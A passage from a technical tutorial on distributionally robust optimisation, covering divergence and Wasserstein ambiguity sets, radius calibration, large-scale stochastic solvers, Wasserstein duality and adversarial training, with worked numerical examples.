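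Factors of two are easy to get wrong here because papers use different conventions. Duchi and colleagues normalise the generator so that φ″(1) = 2 and use the radius ρ/n, which corresponds to ρ/(2n) for half chi-square. Namkoong and Duchi use half chi-square and also write the radius as ρ/n, but their ρ isn't the same quantile. Using a radius of 3.84/n with a half chi-square ball gives 4.98 for A, a margin of 2.8 standard errors.

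The guarantee weakens if several decisions are tied for best, because the reported optimum is then the smallest of several noisy bounds. With ten tied decisions whose errors are independent, each upper bound holds with probability 0.975, but all ten hold with probability of only about 0.78. Dependence between observations also weakens the guarantee. Duchi and colleagues show that the limit then involves the long-run variance of the loss. If the correlation between losses one day apart is 0.5 and halves with each further day, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary one, and a nominal 95% interval covers the truth about 74% of the time. Tripling the radius restores the 95% coverage. When the correlations are unknown, Duchi and colleagues suggest splitting the record into consecutive blocks and measuring how much the robust value varies between them.

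### One decision or all of them

Most people want a bound on the loss of the decision they are about to take, rather than on the optimal value. They picked that decision because it looked good in the data, so Lam asks for a bound that holds for all decisions at once, with a margin for each decision proportional to its standard deviation. He calls a ball "best" if the probability that the bound holds for all decisions tends to exactly 95%.

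He tested reverse KL balls on a newsvendor problem with exponential demand of mean 20, rounded to a few possible values. With a single fixed order quantity, 30 observations and 1,000 repetitions, the radius meant to cover the whole distribution gave correct intervals 99.6% to 100% of the time. The radius based on one degree of freedom gave correct intervals 94% to 95% of the time. When twenty order quantities were checked together, the intervals from that smaller radius were correct for all of them only 86% to 87% of the time.

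Lam's remedy is a quantile between the two. At each decision, the error of the average loss divided by its standard error is roughly a standard normal variable. Lam squares this variable, takes the maximum over all decisions, and sets ρ to the 95% quantile of that maximum. The errors at neighbouring order quantities are strongly correlated, so the quantile is not much above 3.84. Coverage returned to 94–95%.

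These balls are too small to be confidence regions for the distribution. If demand is continuous, a ball around the data cannot contain the true distribution, because the adversary can only reweight observed values. The bound still works in that case, and with 80 observations of continuous demand, Lam's radius covered all twenty quantities 95% of the time.

The worst case over a ball is convex in the decision when the loss is, but the sum of the mean and 1.96 standard errors need not be. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, with a loss of 1 in one and |x| in the other. The mean plus two standard deviations is 1 at x = −1 and at x = 1, but 1.5 at x = 0, where no loss exceeds 1.

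### Radii that shrink and radii that do not

All these radii are proportional to 1/n. In *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet and Shapiro (2023) show that the robust margin becomes negligible relative to the sampling error if r falls faster than 1/n, and much larger than the sampling error if r falls more slowly. They would choose a radius that falls more slowly only if the future may differ substantially from the data. Total variation is an exception because its generator has a kink at 1. Its radius of 0.019 adds only 0.17 to A's mean, about half a standard error, and the radius has to shrink like 1/√n for the margin to stay proportional to the sampling error.

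In Lam's result, every smooth generator gives the same margin to leading order, so the result does not single out reverse KL. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, get a unique answer by imposing a stronger requirement. They define disappointment as the event that the true expected cost exceeds the predicted cost, and they look for the lowest prediction whose probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as exp(−rn), whatever the true distribution is. The prediction can be any continuous function of the observed frequencies and need not be defined as a worst case. The best one is the worst-case expected cost over the reverse KL ball of radius r.

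The reason is Sanov's theorem. If Q is the true distribution, the frequencies in n samples are close to P with probability roughly exp(−n · KL(P, Q)). Suppose a method predicts less than the worst case at some P. Then some Q with KL(P, Q) < r has a higher expected cost than the prediction. If that Q is the truth, the decision-maker is disappointed whenever the data look like P, and the probability of this falls more slowly than exp(−rn). So if the probability of disappointment has to fall at least as fast as exp(−rn), the method can't predict less than the worst case. Predicting the worst case is enough, because disappointment then requires KL(P, Q) to be at least r.

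Here r is a rate of decay that stays fixed as data accumulate, so the prediction never converges to the true cost. The rate is asymptotic and does not guarantee an error probability for a hundred observations. Solving exp(−100r) = 0.05 gives r = 0.03 and a bound of about 4.9 for A, but that bound does not have guaranteed 95% coverage. The standard finite-sample version of Sanov's theorem multiplies the exponential by (n + 1)⁴ for four outcomes, and guaranteeing 5% that way takes a radius of about 0.21. The theorem also assumes finitely many outcomes. The radii based on 1/n are therefore the better choice for a 95% bound.

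### Whether robustness lowers the average loss

A valid bound is worth having, but when the data and future outcomes share a distribution, the robust decision usually can't do much better on average than the decision that minimises the average loss on the data. Lam and Wang (2026) show this in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*.

They measure a decision by its excess loss, which is its true expected loss minus the best achievable. Near a smooth optimum, excess loss is proportional to the squared error in the decision. The error of the average-loss decision is of order 1/√n, so its excess loss is about C/n for some constant C. A first-order improvement means a smaller C.

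A ball of radius r shifts the decision by an amount proportional to √r. The square of the systematic part of this shift adds a term of order r to the excess loss. The rest of the shift varies with the data and may offset the sampling error, which would reduce the excess loss by order √r/n. The net gain is largest when r is of order 1/n², and is then also of order 1/n². A radius this small is far too small to give a confidence bound. At the confidence-bound radius, the systematic shift is of the same order as the sampling error. If it equals one standard error of the decision, it doubles the average excess loss.

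The exception is a problem where the robust decision under the true distribution is also the ordinary best decision, so that the systematic shift is zero. Estimating the centre of symmetric noise is like this. A constant radius can then lower C, provided that the varying part of the shift is correlated with the sampling error. Lam and Wang worked this out for linear regression with a chi-square ball. They let the ball work in either direction, with an adversary who picks the worst distribution (pessimistic) or a friend who picks the best one (optimistic). The directions in this table come from the simplest case, with no explanatory variables:

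| Noise | Squared-error loss | Absolute-error loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Pessimistic ball helps | Pessimistic ball helps |
| Normal | No first-order gain | Pessimistic ball helps |
| Laplace | Optimistic ball helps | No first-order gain |
| t, more than 4 degrees of freedom | Optimistic ball helps | Pessimistic ball helps |
| Shifted exponential | No first-order gain | No first-order gain |

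The pessimistic ball gives large errors more weight, which pulls the estimate towards the midpoint of the extremes. For uniform noise, that midpoint is a better estimate of the centre than the average. For Laplace noise the median is better, and moving towards it means giving large errors less weight. So under squared error, the pessimistic ball moves the estimate the wrong way in the heavy-tailed cases, where people are most likely to want robustness. Exponential noise is asymmetric, so a constant radius would leave a bias that no amount of data removes. The gain depends on correct knowledge of the problem, which is why Lam and Wang speak of "no free lunch".

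Namkoong and Duchi have an example that seems to contradict this. The task is to guess the median of a variable X that is −1, 0 or 1, with loss |θ − X| − |X| for a guess θ. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, and there are 100 observations. The right guess is 0, and guessing 1 or −1 has an expected loss 0.1 higher. Minimising the average loss gives 1 or −1 whenever more than half of the observations have that value, which happens about 27% of the time. Guessing 0 always gives a loss of zero, so its loss has no variance and gets no robust margin. With a margin of 1.96 standard errors, the minimiser is 1 or −1 only if at least 60 observations have that value, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

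The two results are compatible because the expected loss in this example has a kink at the best guess, so Lam and Wang's smoothness condition fails. The advantage of order 1/√n also requires the probability of 0 to shrink as n grows. With a fixed probability, both methods soon find the right guess. Namkoong and Duchi describe the example as specially constructed, but it shows that a variance penalty helps when the data barely distinguish the options and the best option also has the least variable loss.

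### When the future may differ from the data

With a million observations, the confidence-bound radius is 0.000002, however much conditions may change next year. A modeller who wants protection against such change has to set the radius another way.

One way to set the radius is to judge how much a group in the data might grow. If a group's share may grow from α to α′ while behaviour within and outside the group stays the same, the half chi-square divergence is at most (α′ − α)²/(2α(1 − α)). For growth from 25% to 40%, this bound is 0.06, the radius that a 95% interval would use for 32 observations. With this radius, A's worst case is 5.22, compared with 5.2 if the growing group is exactly the cases that lose 10.

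A more cautious modeller may want protection in case all future cases come from one unknown group, assuming only that the group makes up at least a share α of the data. No outcome can then become more than 1/α times as likely, so the cap on ratios matches this assumption exactly. With α = 0.8, A's worst case under the cap is 4.75. The smallest half chi-square ball that contains all such groups has radius (1/α − 1)/2 = 0.125 and gives a worst case of 5.77, because it also includes distributions that put far more weight on the loss of 10. With α = 0.25, A's worst case under the cap is 10. Real groups rarely consist of only the worst cases, so even the cap is pessimistic.

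Anderson, Hansen and Sargent calibrate λ by detection-error probabilities. Each candidate λ has a worst distribution Q, and a likelihood-ratio test on n observations is used to decide whether they came from P or from Q. The detection error is the average of the test's two error rates. If it is close to one half, the test does little better than guessing, so it is reasonable to worry about Q. An error close to zero means that n observations would already have been enough to rule Q out. When Q is close to P, the error is about Φ(−√(nr/2)), where Φ is the normal distribution function and r is the divergence of Q. At n = 100, the radius of 0.019 corresponds to an error of 16%.

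Detection errors of 10% to 20% are common targets. For A, a 10% error corresponds to a radius of 0.033 and a λ of about 14, and a 20% error to a radius of 0.014 and a λ of about 21. A's penalised score is then 4.45 or 4.30, which beats B, but in the matching balls A scores 4.91 or 4.60 and loses to B. For half chi-square, the penalised score always adds exactly half of the matching ball's margin, so it should not be read as a confidence bound. The detection error also depends on n, and no test on past data can detect a change that hasn't happened yet. Calibrating by detection error suits short records, such as macroeconomic series, better than long ones.

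The most direct check uses data that have already shifted. With five years of records, one can fit the decision on the first three years for several values of λ, compare the results on the fourth, and keep the fifth for a final test. Shuffling the years together before splitting them would not work, because all the parts would then have the same distribution, and Lam and Wang find little to gain in that setting. The method assumes that the coming change will resemble past ones, and with only one or two past changes the choice of λ is very noisy.

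One can also set r to the divergence measured between one year and the next, but sampling error inflates this estimate. Even two samples of 100 from the same four-outcome distribution have an average half chi-square divergence of about 0.03.

One problem can cover both sampling error and future change, because variational preferences allow a penalty that is zero up to a radius r₀, set by the sampling error, and rises at a constant rate per unit of divergence beyond it. The dual is the usual one for a ball of radius r₀, with the variable λ capped at that rate. For A, with r₀ = 0.019 and a rate of 10, the worst case is 4.82, compared with 4.69 for the ball alone and 4.63 for the linear penalty alone.

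## Computing the solution on large data sets

Once the generator and its strength are fixed, the remaining task is to minimise the dual objective over x, η and, for a ball, λ. This takes seconds with a few thousand records. With millions, each step can use only a few records, and a robust loss computed from so few is too low on average.

### Using every record at each step

For the KL penalty form, the procedure is:

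1. Compute the loss of every record under the current decision.
2. Subtract the largest loss, divide by λ, exponentiate, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. These are the adversary's weights.
3. Average the gradients of the losses with these weights, move the decision a small step in the opposite direction, and start again.

The weighted average in step 3 is the exact gradient. Changing x also changes the worst Q, but Q already maximises the objective, so that change has no first-order effect. Each step requires one loss and one gradient per record, the same as average-loss training on the full data.

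A KL ball also requires a search for λ after step 1. As λ falls, the divergence of the worst Q rises from 0 towards a limit, which is log 4 for decision A. *RAD-TFM* (2026) proves that exactly one λ matches each radius below that limit, so bisection works. For A with radius r = 0.25, λ = 5 gives a divergence of 0.31 and λ = 10 gives 0.07. The midpoint, 7.5, gives 0.14, which is too small, so the correct λ lies between 5 and 7.5. Ten more halvings locate it to within 0.003, at about 5.6. Each halving needs a pass over the stored losses but no new gradients.

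For half chi-square we sort the losses. The ratios are 1 + (ℓ − η)/λ, or zero where that is negative. If the k largest of n losses keep positive weight, the ratios average to 1 when

η = (average of those k losses) − λ(n − k)/k

For A at λ = 2, keeping all four losses gives η = 4 and a negative ratio for the loss of 1, so we drop it. Keeping three gives η = 4.33 and a negative ratio for the loss of 2. Keeping two gives η = 4.5 and ratios of 0.25 and 3.75. Both are positive, so this is the solution. Sorting takes on the order of n log n operations, which is usually negligible compared with computing n gradients.

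If the loss is convex and simple enough, a conic solver can solve the whole problem at once. Gurobi and MOSEK accept the conic quadratic programmes that arise from half chi-square, and MOSEK, Clarabel and SCS accept the exponential cones that arise from KL.

*DRO* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes an open-source Python library, dro, that builds these reformulations for prediction problems. It covers KL, chi-square, total variation, the conditional value at risk and several Wasserstein methods. It solves linear and kernel models exactly, and trains tree ensembles and neural networks approximately. A KL fit took 0.18 seconds on 1,000 records and 2.25 seconds on 10,000. Without the library's batched constraints, the larger fit took 32 seconds. If solve time kept growing at the same rate, a million records would take about six minutes, if memory allowed, so an exact solve is often still practical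 for a linear model. *RSOME in Python* introduces a modelling package that is better suited to problems where users write their own constraints, such as a newsvendor or a production plan.

### Why random batches mislead

Average-loss training scales well because the gradient of one random record equals the full gradient on average. This fails under robustness, because a record's weight depends on how its loss compares with all the others. If we draw small batches from A's four outcomes with replacement, and solve the adversary's problem inside each batch at λ = 5, the KL results are:

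| Records used | Average value | Average weight on the loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| Two | 4.57 | 0.37 |
| All four outcomes | 5.46 | 0.62 |

With one record per batch, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the plain loss. Training on single records therefore minimises the average loss, whatever λ is, and would choose A over B. For larger batches of n records, the shortfall is roughly 1.8/n, or about 0.2 with ten records and 0.02 with a hundred.

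Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that batch values are too low on average for any f-divergence, in both the penalty and the ball form. The true value uses the single η (and λ, for a ball) that minimises the average over all records. Each batch value is instead minimised separately, and the average of separate minima can't exceed the minimum of the average.

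The effect is simplest for half chi-square, whose penalised value is the mean plus the variance divided by 2λ. The variance within a sample of n is on average 1 − 1/n times the true variance, which is the error statisticians correct by dividing by n − 1. For batches of two, the average value is 4.63 instead of 5.25.

### The trouble with averaging exponentials

KL adds a second difficulty, which is noise. Bach (2026), in *Exploding variance of means of exponentials*, illustrates it with n independent normal variables z of variance σ². If we estimate the mean of exp(z) by the sample average, the relative squared error is

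(e^(σ²) − 1)/n

Reaching a typical error of 10% takes about 170 samples when σ = 1 and about 810,000 when σ = 3. In the robust problem, σ is the standard deviation of the loss divided by λ, so losses with a standard deviation of 3 require the larger sample when λ = 1.

The sample average of exp(z) is noisy because rare large values dominate it. At σ = 3, half of the mean of exp(z) comes from values of z at least three standard deviations above its mean, and only about one sample in 740 is that large. Taking the logarithm afterwards doesn't help, because for large n the variance of the logarithm is also about (e^(σ²) − 1)/n.

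Bach's remedy avoids exponentials altogether. It starts from an identity for the KL generator:

t log t − t + 1 = ∫₀¹ (1 − ρ)(t − 1)²/(ρt + 1 − ρ) dρ

KL is therefore a weighted average, over ρ from 0 to 1 with weights 2(1 − ρ), of the divergences with generators (t − 1)²/(2(ρt + 1 − ρ)). These are weighted chi-square divergences, and ρ = 0 gives half the chi-square divergence. For the earlier Q with ratios 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 2.2, these divergences equal 0.25 at ρ = 0, 0.207 at ρ = ½ and 0.234 at ρ = 1. Their weighted average over all ρ is the KL divergence, 0.221.

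Each of these divergences has a dual formula that contains only a function u and its square:

max over u of { E_Q[u − ρu²/2] − E_P[u + (1 − ρ)u²/2] }

If u is a linear combination of chosen features of the outcome, finding the best coefficients is a least-squares problem that needs only the means and second moments of the features under P and Q. *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation* (Bach, 2026) then replaces the integral over ρ with an eigenvalue calculation, which gives a closed-form estimate of the KL divergence. With exact moments, the estimate never exceeds the true divergence, and the two are equal if the features are rich enough. In experiments on synthetic data, this method was competitive with the usual one based on exponentials.

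In robust optimisation, the remedy is most useful for measuring how far this year's records are from last year's, which can inform the choice of radius. It requires moments of both distributions, and nobody has samples from the worst-case Q, so it doesn't find that Q directly.

### Stochastic methods for convex losses

The simplest stochastic method optimises η alongside x. At a fixed λ, the dual objective is an average of one term per record, η + λφ*((ℓ − η)/λ), so the gradient from a randomly drawn record is correct on average. This works for the cap on ratios and the half chi-square penalty. It is unstable with KL, because a single record with a large loss can produce an enormous gradient.

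When the ambiguity set is a ball, λ is also a variable, and the noise grows without bound as λ approaches zero. In their 2016 paper *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, Namkoong and Duchi report that stochastic gradient descent on this dual failed in extensive simulations, even when they kept λ above a positive lower bound that shrank over time.

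They instead treat the problem as a game between the decision-maker and the adversary, and store the adversary's weight for every record:

1. Draw record i with probability equal to its current weight pᵢ.
2. Move x a step against the gradient of that record's loss.
3. Estimate the whole list of losses by ℓᵢ/pᵢ for record i and zero for the rest.
4. Raise the weights in proportion to the estimated losses, then move them back to the nearest point in the ball.
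5. After the last step, return the average of all the decisions.

The estimate in step 3 is correct on average because record i is drawn with probability pᵢ. It is very noisy when pᵢ is tiny, so for half chi-square Namkoong and Duchi keep every weight above a floor. Step 4 doesn't need a pass over all n weights because only one of them has a new loss estimate. A balanced search tree that stores partial sums reduces the work to the order of log n.

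The number of steps grows with n times the radius. A radius based on sampling error shrinks like 1/n, so this product stays constant and the method takes little more computation than average-loss training. With a fixed radius of 0.06 and a million records, the product is 60,000, and the guarantee is no longer attractive.

Levy and colleagues return to batches and control the bias. Their basic method draws a batch, finds the adversary's weights within it by sorting, and uses them to compute the gradient. For half chi-square with a penalty, the bias is at most of order B²/(λn), where B is the range of the losses and n the batch size. For the cap it is of order B/√(αn), where α is the share of worst cases protected, so protecting the worst 1% takes much larger batches than protecting the worst half for the same bias.

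They can also remove most of the bias with a multilevel estimate:

1. Compute the robust gradient on a small batch of n₀ records.
2. Pick a random number J, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on up to a maximum.
3. Draw a batch of 2^J × n₀ records. Compute its robust gradient and subtract the average of the gradients on its two halves.
4. Divide this difference by the probability of J and add it to the gradient from step 1.

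On average, the difference in step 3 is the change in the gradient when the batch doubles to that size. Dividing by the probability gives each change its full weight, so the changes add up to the gradient for the largest batch. For A's value, the doubling from one record to two contributes 0.57, and later doublings contribute the remaining 0.89. With n₀ = 10 and a largest batch of 5,120, the estimate uses about 100 records on average.

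The table gives the number of single-record gradients needed to come within ε of the optimal value, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. N is the number of records.

| Method | Cap, worst share α | Half chi-square penalty | Half chi-square ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records at each step | N/ε² | N/ε² | N/ε² |
| η as an extra variable | 1/(α²ε²) | 1/(λ²ε²) | no guarantee |
| Two-player game | | | (1 + rN)/ε² |
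| Multilevel batches | 1/(αε²) | 1/(λε²) | r/ε³ |

Levy and colleagues prove that no method using random records can do essentially better than the last row for the cap and the penalty. For the ball, a gap remained because the known lower bound was r/ε². AI agents now search for improvements to bounds of this kind. In *LongTails*, Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026) used them to find more than 100 new results across optimisation, each with a proof checked in the Lean language.

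Levy and colleagues ran experiments with linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, for a digit data set and for ImageNet. To get within 2% of the best value on digits, using all records at every step took 9 to 16 times as much work as using batches of 50 to 5,000. On ImageNet it took 27 to 36 times as much. The bias was small for almost every batch size above 10. The multilevel method was slower in practice because its gradients were noisier, so they favour plain batches with a well-tuned size and learning rate. They tested the cap and half chi-square but not the pure KL penalty, and I doubt batches of ten would be enough for KL at a small λ.

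### Exponential tilting and non-convex models

Machine learning researchers often call the KL penalty form tilted training. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) defines it as the log-mean-exp with a tilt γ in place of 1/λ. A negative tilt gives large losses less weight. At γ = −0.2, decision A scores 3.05, below its mean of 4. This lower score may be appropriate if the loss of 10 is a recording error.

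A common way to train with a positive tilt is to keep a running estimate m of the mean of exp(ℓ/λ) over all the data. Each batch moves m slightly towards its own average, and each record's gradient is weighted by exp(ℓ/λ)/m. Since m carries information from earlier batches, the bias is smaller than if each batch were normalised by its own average, but m lags behind when the model changes quickly. *A Geometry-Aware Efficient Algorithm for Compositional Entropic Risk Minimization* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists non-convergence and numerical instability among the problems of existing algorithms for such objectives, and proposes a method, SCENT, to address them. One use is recognising a face among hundreds of thousands, where even the sum for a single image is too long to compute.

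Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, change the divergence instead of the algorithm. Their "Safe KL" adds a term to the KL generator that stops any density ratio from exceeding 1/ρ, where ρ is a small number the user chooses. In the dual, log(1 + ρe^s)/ρ replaces the exponential e^s and grows only linearly for large s. With η as an extra variable, batch gradients are then correct on average, and their weights stay below 1/ρ. For A at λ = 5, the value is 5.02 with ρ = 0.1 and within 0.01 of the KL value of 5.46 with ρ = 0.001.

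On a housing data set with 20,640 records and a linear model, Safe KL typically beat Levy and colleagues' batch gradient for small batches and matched it for batches of 1,000. Gladin and colleagues also trained a small neural network on digit images with 25% wrong labels, in a variant where the adversary could alter the images as well. They compared Safe KL with an older method that drops the logarithm and minimises the average exponential. In one setting the older method reached an objective of 1.79, while Safe KL reached 1.35 with ρ = 0.01 and 4.76 with ρ = 1 (lower is better). The user therefore has to tune ρ. The convergence theorem covers only convex losses.

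For neural networks in general, the loss is not convex in x, so the algorithms are guaranteed only to find a point where the gradient is small, which need not be near the best solution. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) treats a penalty related to the Wasserstein distance, with an inner loop that searches for η and an outer loop that updates the model. Bringing the average gradient norm below δ takes on the order of 1/δ⁴ gradients, so halving δ requires about 16 times as many.

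*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) proposes ALSO, an optimiser that updates the model and the adversary's weights together. The analysis assumes that the gradient estimates for both are correct on average. With simple sampling, the bound on their variance grows at least as fast as the square of the number of weights. Training is therefore much easier with one weight per class or region than with one per record.

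### Checking a finished solve

The robust value estimated from batches during training is too low on average, so evaluating the final decision requires one pass over all the data. This pass computes only losses, not gradients.

The first test compares the dual value, which is never below the true value, with the penalised loss under some Q, which is never above it. Suppose a solver for A at λ = 5 stops at η = 5. The KL dual is then 5.48, and the Q with weights 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.55 gives a penalised loss of 5.40, so the true value is between 5.40 and 5.48. If the gap stays large after many steps, the cause is usually a bug or a bad step size. This test also works for neural networks.

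The ratios provide a second test. At η = 5 they average 1.097 instead of 1, so η is too low. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives a valid Q but hides this error, so it is better to check the sum first. Safe KL ratios must also average 1 at the best η. Under half chi-square, the signs of the weights also need checking.

Neither test shows that x is optimal. To check optimality, one can fix the final Q and minimise the penalised loss over x, which is ordinary weighted training. The minimum is a lower bound on the best robust value, and the worst case of the solver's x is an upper bound. Suppose the stake can be split between A and B, with a half chi-square penalty at λ = 5, and the solver puts a quarter in A. Its worst case is 4.453. With the matching Q fixed, the minimum is 4.422, reached by putting everything in B, so the solver's plan is at most 0.031 worse than the best one. The best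 plan puts a fifth in A and has a worst case of 4.45, so the actual gap is 0.003. With a neural network the lower bound isn't available, because training can't be guaranteed to find the minimum over x.

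## Building a Wasserstein penalty

The KL and half chi-square adversaries can make A's loss of 10 more likely, but they can't change its size. A Wasserstein adversary keeps the weight of each observation and moves the observation itself, so it can turn the 10 into an 11. The penalty depends on how far the observation moves.

### The cheapest way to move probability

The definition starts from a cost c(z, z′), the price of moving one unit of probability from outcome z to outcome z′. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan lists how much sand goes from each place to each other place, so that the pile P ends up in the shape of Q. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

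W(Q, P) = min over plans of E[c(Z, Z′)]

Here Z is where a grain starts, with distribution P, and Z′ is where it ends, with distribution Q.

Let the outcomes be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, let A's loss equal the outcome, and let Q again have weights 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.55. One plan moves 0.15 from outcome 1, 0.10 from outcome 2 and 0.05 from outcome 3, all to outcome 10. With distance as the transport cost, the total is 0.15 × 9 + 0.10 × 8 + 0.05 × 7 = 2.5. No plan has a lower total, because the mean has to rise from 4 to 6.5, and moving one unit of probability a distance d raises the mean by at most d. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality generalises this argument. With distance as the cost, W(Q, P) is the largest difference between the averages of f under Q and under P, over all functions f whose slope stays between −1 and 1.

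The best plan depends on the cost. With squared distance, the plan above costs 21. Shifting sand along the line, with 0.15 going from 1 to 2, 0.20 from 2 to 3, 0.05 from 2 to 10 and 0.25 from 3 to 10, lowers the cost to 15.8. Many papers use the p-th power of distance as the cost and then take the p-th root, so they would report a 2-Wasserstein distance of √15.8 ≈ 4.0. A 2-Wasserstein radius must be squared before it goes into the formulas below, which use the cost before the root.

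The transport cost must be nonnegative, and zero when a point does not move. Otherwise the modeller can choose it freely, and can make it infinite for changes that make no sense. For labelled images, a common choice is the squared distance between images, with an infinite cost for changing the label.

### The dual

The penalty form is the same as before, with W in place of the divergence:

V(λ) = max over Q of {E_Q[ℓ] − λW(Q, P)}

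The short proof below comes from *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* by Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022). Subtracting the smallest cost is the same as taking the largest value of minus the cost. So instead of choosing Q and then the cheapest plan, the adversary can choose the plan directly:

V(λ) = max over plans starting from P of E[ℓ(Z′) − λc(Z, Z′)]

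Nothing now restricts where the plan ends. The adversary can therefore deal with each starting outcome separately, and it does best by sending all the probability at z to the z′ with the largest value of ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′). This gives

V(λ) = E_P[max over z′ of {ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′)}]

Each starting outcome keeps its probability, so this dual has no η, but it needs a separate search for every data point.

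The proof requires that the average loss under P is not −∞, and that choosing the best destination for each point separately gives the same value as choosing a whole plan. Zhang and colleagues call the second condition interchangeability. It always holds for a finite data set, and for continuous P it is a technical condition about measurability. The loss need not be convex or continuous. If no best z′ exists, the maximum becomes a supremum.

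For a ball, let L(r) be the worst expected loss over all Q with W(Q, P) ≤ r. L is concave in r, since mixing two distributions costs at most the same mixture of their two costs. By definition V(λ) is the largest value of L(r) − λr over all r, so the straight line λr + V(λ) lies on or above the graph of L and is as low as a line of slope λ can be. A concave function equals the lowest of these lines at every point inside its range, and therefore, for r > 0,

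L(r) = min over λ ≥ 0 of {λr + V(λ)}

The formula can fail at r = 0. Suppose P puts all its mass on the outcome 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The true worst case at r = 0 is 0. At any positive radius it is 1, because the mass can move slightly away from 0. The formula gives 1 at r = 0 as well.

Gao and Kleywegt built a nearly worst-case distribution directly, while earlier proofs needed more complex tools. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) used conic duality and assumed finite data, a norm as the cost and piecewise concave losses. Blanchet and Murthy (2019) covered general reference distributions by approximating the outcome space with compact sets, under semicontinuity conditions on the loss and the cost.

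The dual also uses only transport costs between pairs of outcomes, so it avoids computing a distance between distributions. According to Kuhn and colleagues, computing the 2-Wasserstein distance between a continuous distribution and one with only two possible outcomes is already #P-hard, meaning at least as difficult as counting the solutions of hard combinatorial problems.

### The example, worked through

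When the transport cost is distance, the inner problem for decision A is to maximise z′ − λ|z′ − z|. If λ is below 1, increasing z′ always raises the objective, so the value is infinite. If λ is at least 1, z′ = z is optimal and the value is z. For a ball of radius 0.5, the dual is therefore the minimum of 0.5λ + 4 over λ ≥ 1, which is 4.5. The adversary can reach this value by moving every outcome up by 0.5, or by moving only the 10 to 12. A now ties with B, which always loses 4.5.

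Distance is a poor transport cost for the penalty form. By the same calculation, A's penalised score is 4 for every λ ≥ 1 and infinite for every λ < 1, so no choice of λ gives a moderate amount of robustness.

Squared distance behaves better. At λ = 2 the adversary maximises z′ − 2(z′ − z)², whose slope is zero at z′ = z + 0.25. Moving each point by 0.25 adds 0.25 to the loss and incurs a penalty of 0.125, so A scores 4.125. In general each point moves by 1/(2λ) and A scores 4 + 1/(4λ), so B becomes the better choice when λ falls below 0.5.

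### Robustness as regularisation

If the loss changes by at most s per unit of distance, moving probability an average distance of r raises the expected loss by at most rs. With distance as the transport cost, the worst-case expected loss over a ball of radius r is therefore at most the mean loss at the centre plus rs. Kuhn and colleagues report that this bound is exact for convex losses, and for many linear prediction models even when the loss is not convex.

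Logistic regression is the standard case. When only the inputs can move, the steepest slope of the loss is the length of the weight vector. For weights 3 and 4, this length is 5, so a radius of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the average loss. Robust training is then ordinary training plus a penalty on that length. Practitioners used this penalty long before anybody derived it from an adversary. In portfolio choice, the best portfolio approaches an equal split of the money over all the assets as r goes to infinity.

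The formula can be exact only because the adversary may put tiny probabilities on extreme outcomes. Suppose the loss is zero up to 20 and z − 20 beyond that. All four observations have zero loss, yet the formula gives a worst case of 0.5 at r = 0.5. The adversary can move a probability of 0.001 from 10 to 510, for an expected loss of 0.49. Moving smaller probabilities further brings the expected loss closer to 0.5, but no distribution attains it. If outcomes can't exceed 30, the worst case drops to 0.25, so a known limit on the outcomes is worth adding.

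The regulariser can also leave the decision unchanged. A newsvendor who buys at 4 and sells at 10 loses 4x − 10 min(x, Z) on an order of x when demand is Z. Each unit by which demand falls below x adds 10 to the loss, whatever x is. A Wasserstein ball of small radius r around the demand records therefore raises the expected loss of every sensible order by 10r in the worst case, so the robust order is the same as the ordinary one. Changing the order requires a different cost function or another kind of ambiguity set.

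With squared distance and a large λ, a point where the loss has slope s moves by about s/(2λ) and gains about s²/(4λ) after the penalty. The penalised worst case is then roughly the mean loss plus 1/(4λ) times the average squared slope. The slope term favours models whose loss is flat around the data, whereas the half chi-square penalty adds a multiple of the variance of the loss.

### Adversarial training

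Image classifiers can fail on pictures that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice. Adversarial training alters the training pictures in the same way and trains on the results. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derived a version from the Wasserstein penalty:

1. Draw a record z.
2. Starting at z, use gradient ascent on ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′) to find an altered record z′.
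3. Move the model a step against the gradient of its loss at z′.

The more common version, due to Madry and colleagues, caps how far each record may move. Under the penalty, a record can move any distance as long as the loss increases by at least as much as the penalty for the move.

Step 2 is reliable if λ is large enough. Suppose the cost is squared distance and the slope of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most L and the penalty curves downwards by 2λ, so for λ > L/2 the objective has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. Sinha and colleagues prove that, under this kind of condition, training converges at the usual rate for smooth non-convex problems. Their training takes 5 to 10 times as long as average-loss training.

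The dual also gives a certificate, because λr + V(λ) is an upper bound on the worst case for every r. For A at λ = 2, the points move an average squared distance of 0.0625, and at r = 0.0625 the bound equals the worst case, 4.25. At r = 0.25, the same λ gives a bound of 4.625, while the true worst case is 4.5. A bound for the distribution that generated the data needs an extra term for sampling error, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for security-critical uses.

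In their experiment on handwritten digits, λ was large enough to give a single peak for 98% of the training images. Every method they compared reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. Their method held up best against small attacks but did worse than the alternatives against large ones.

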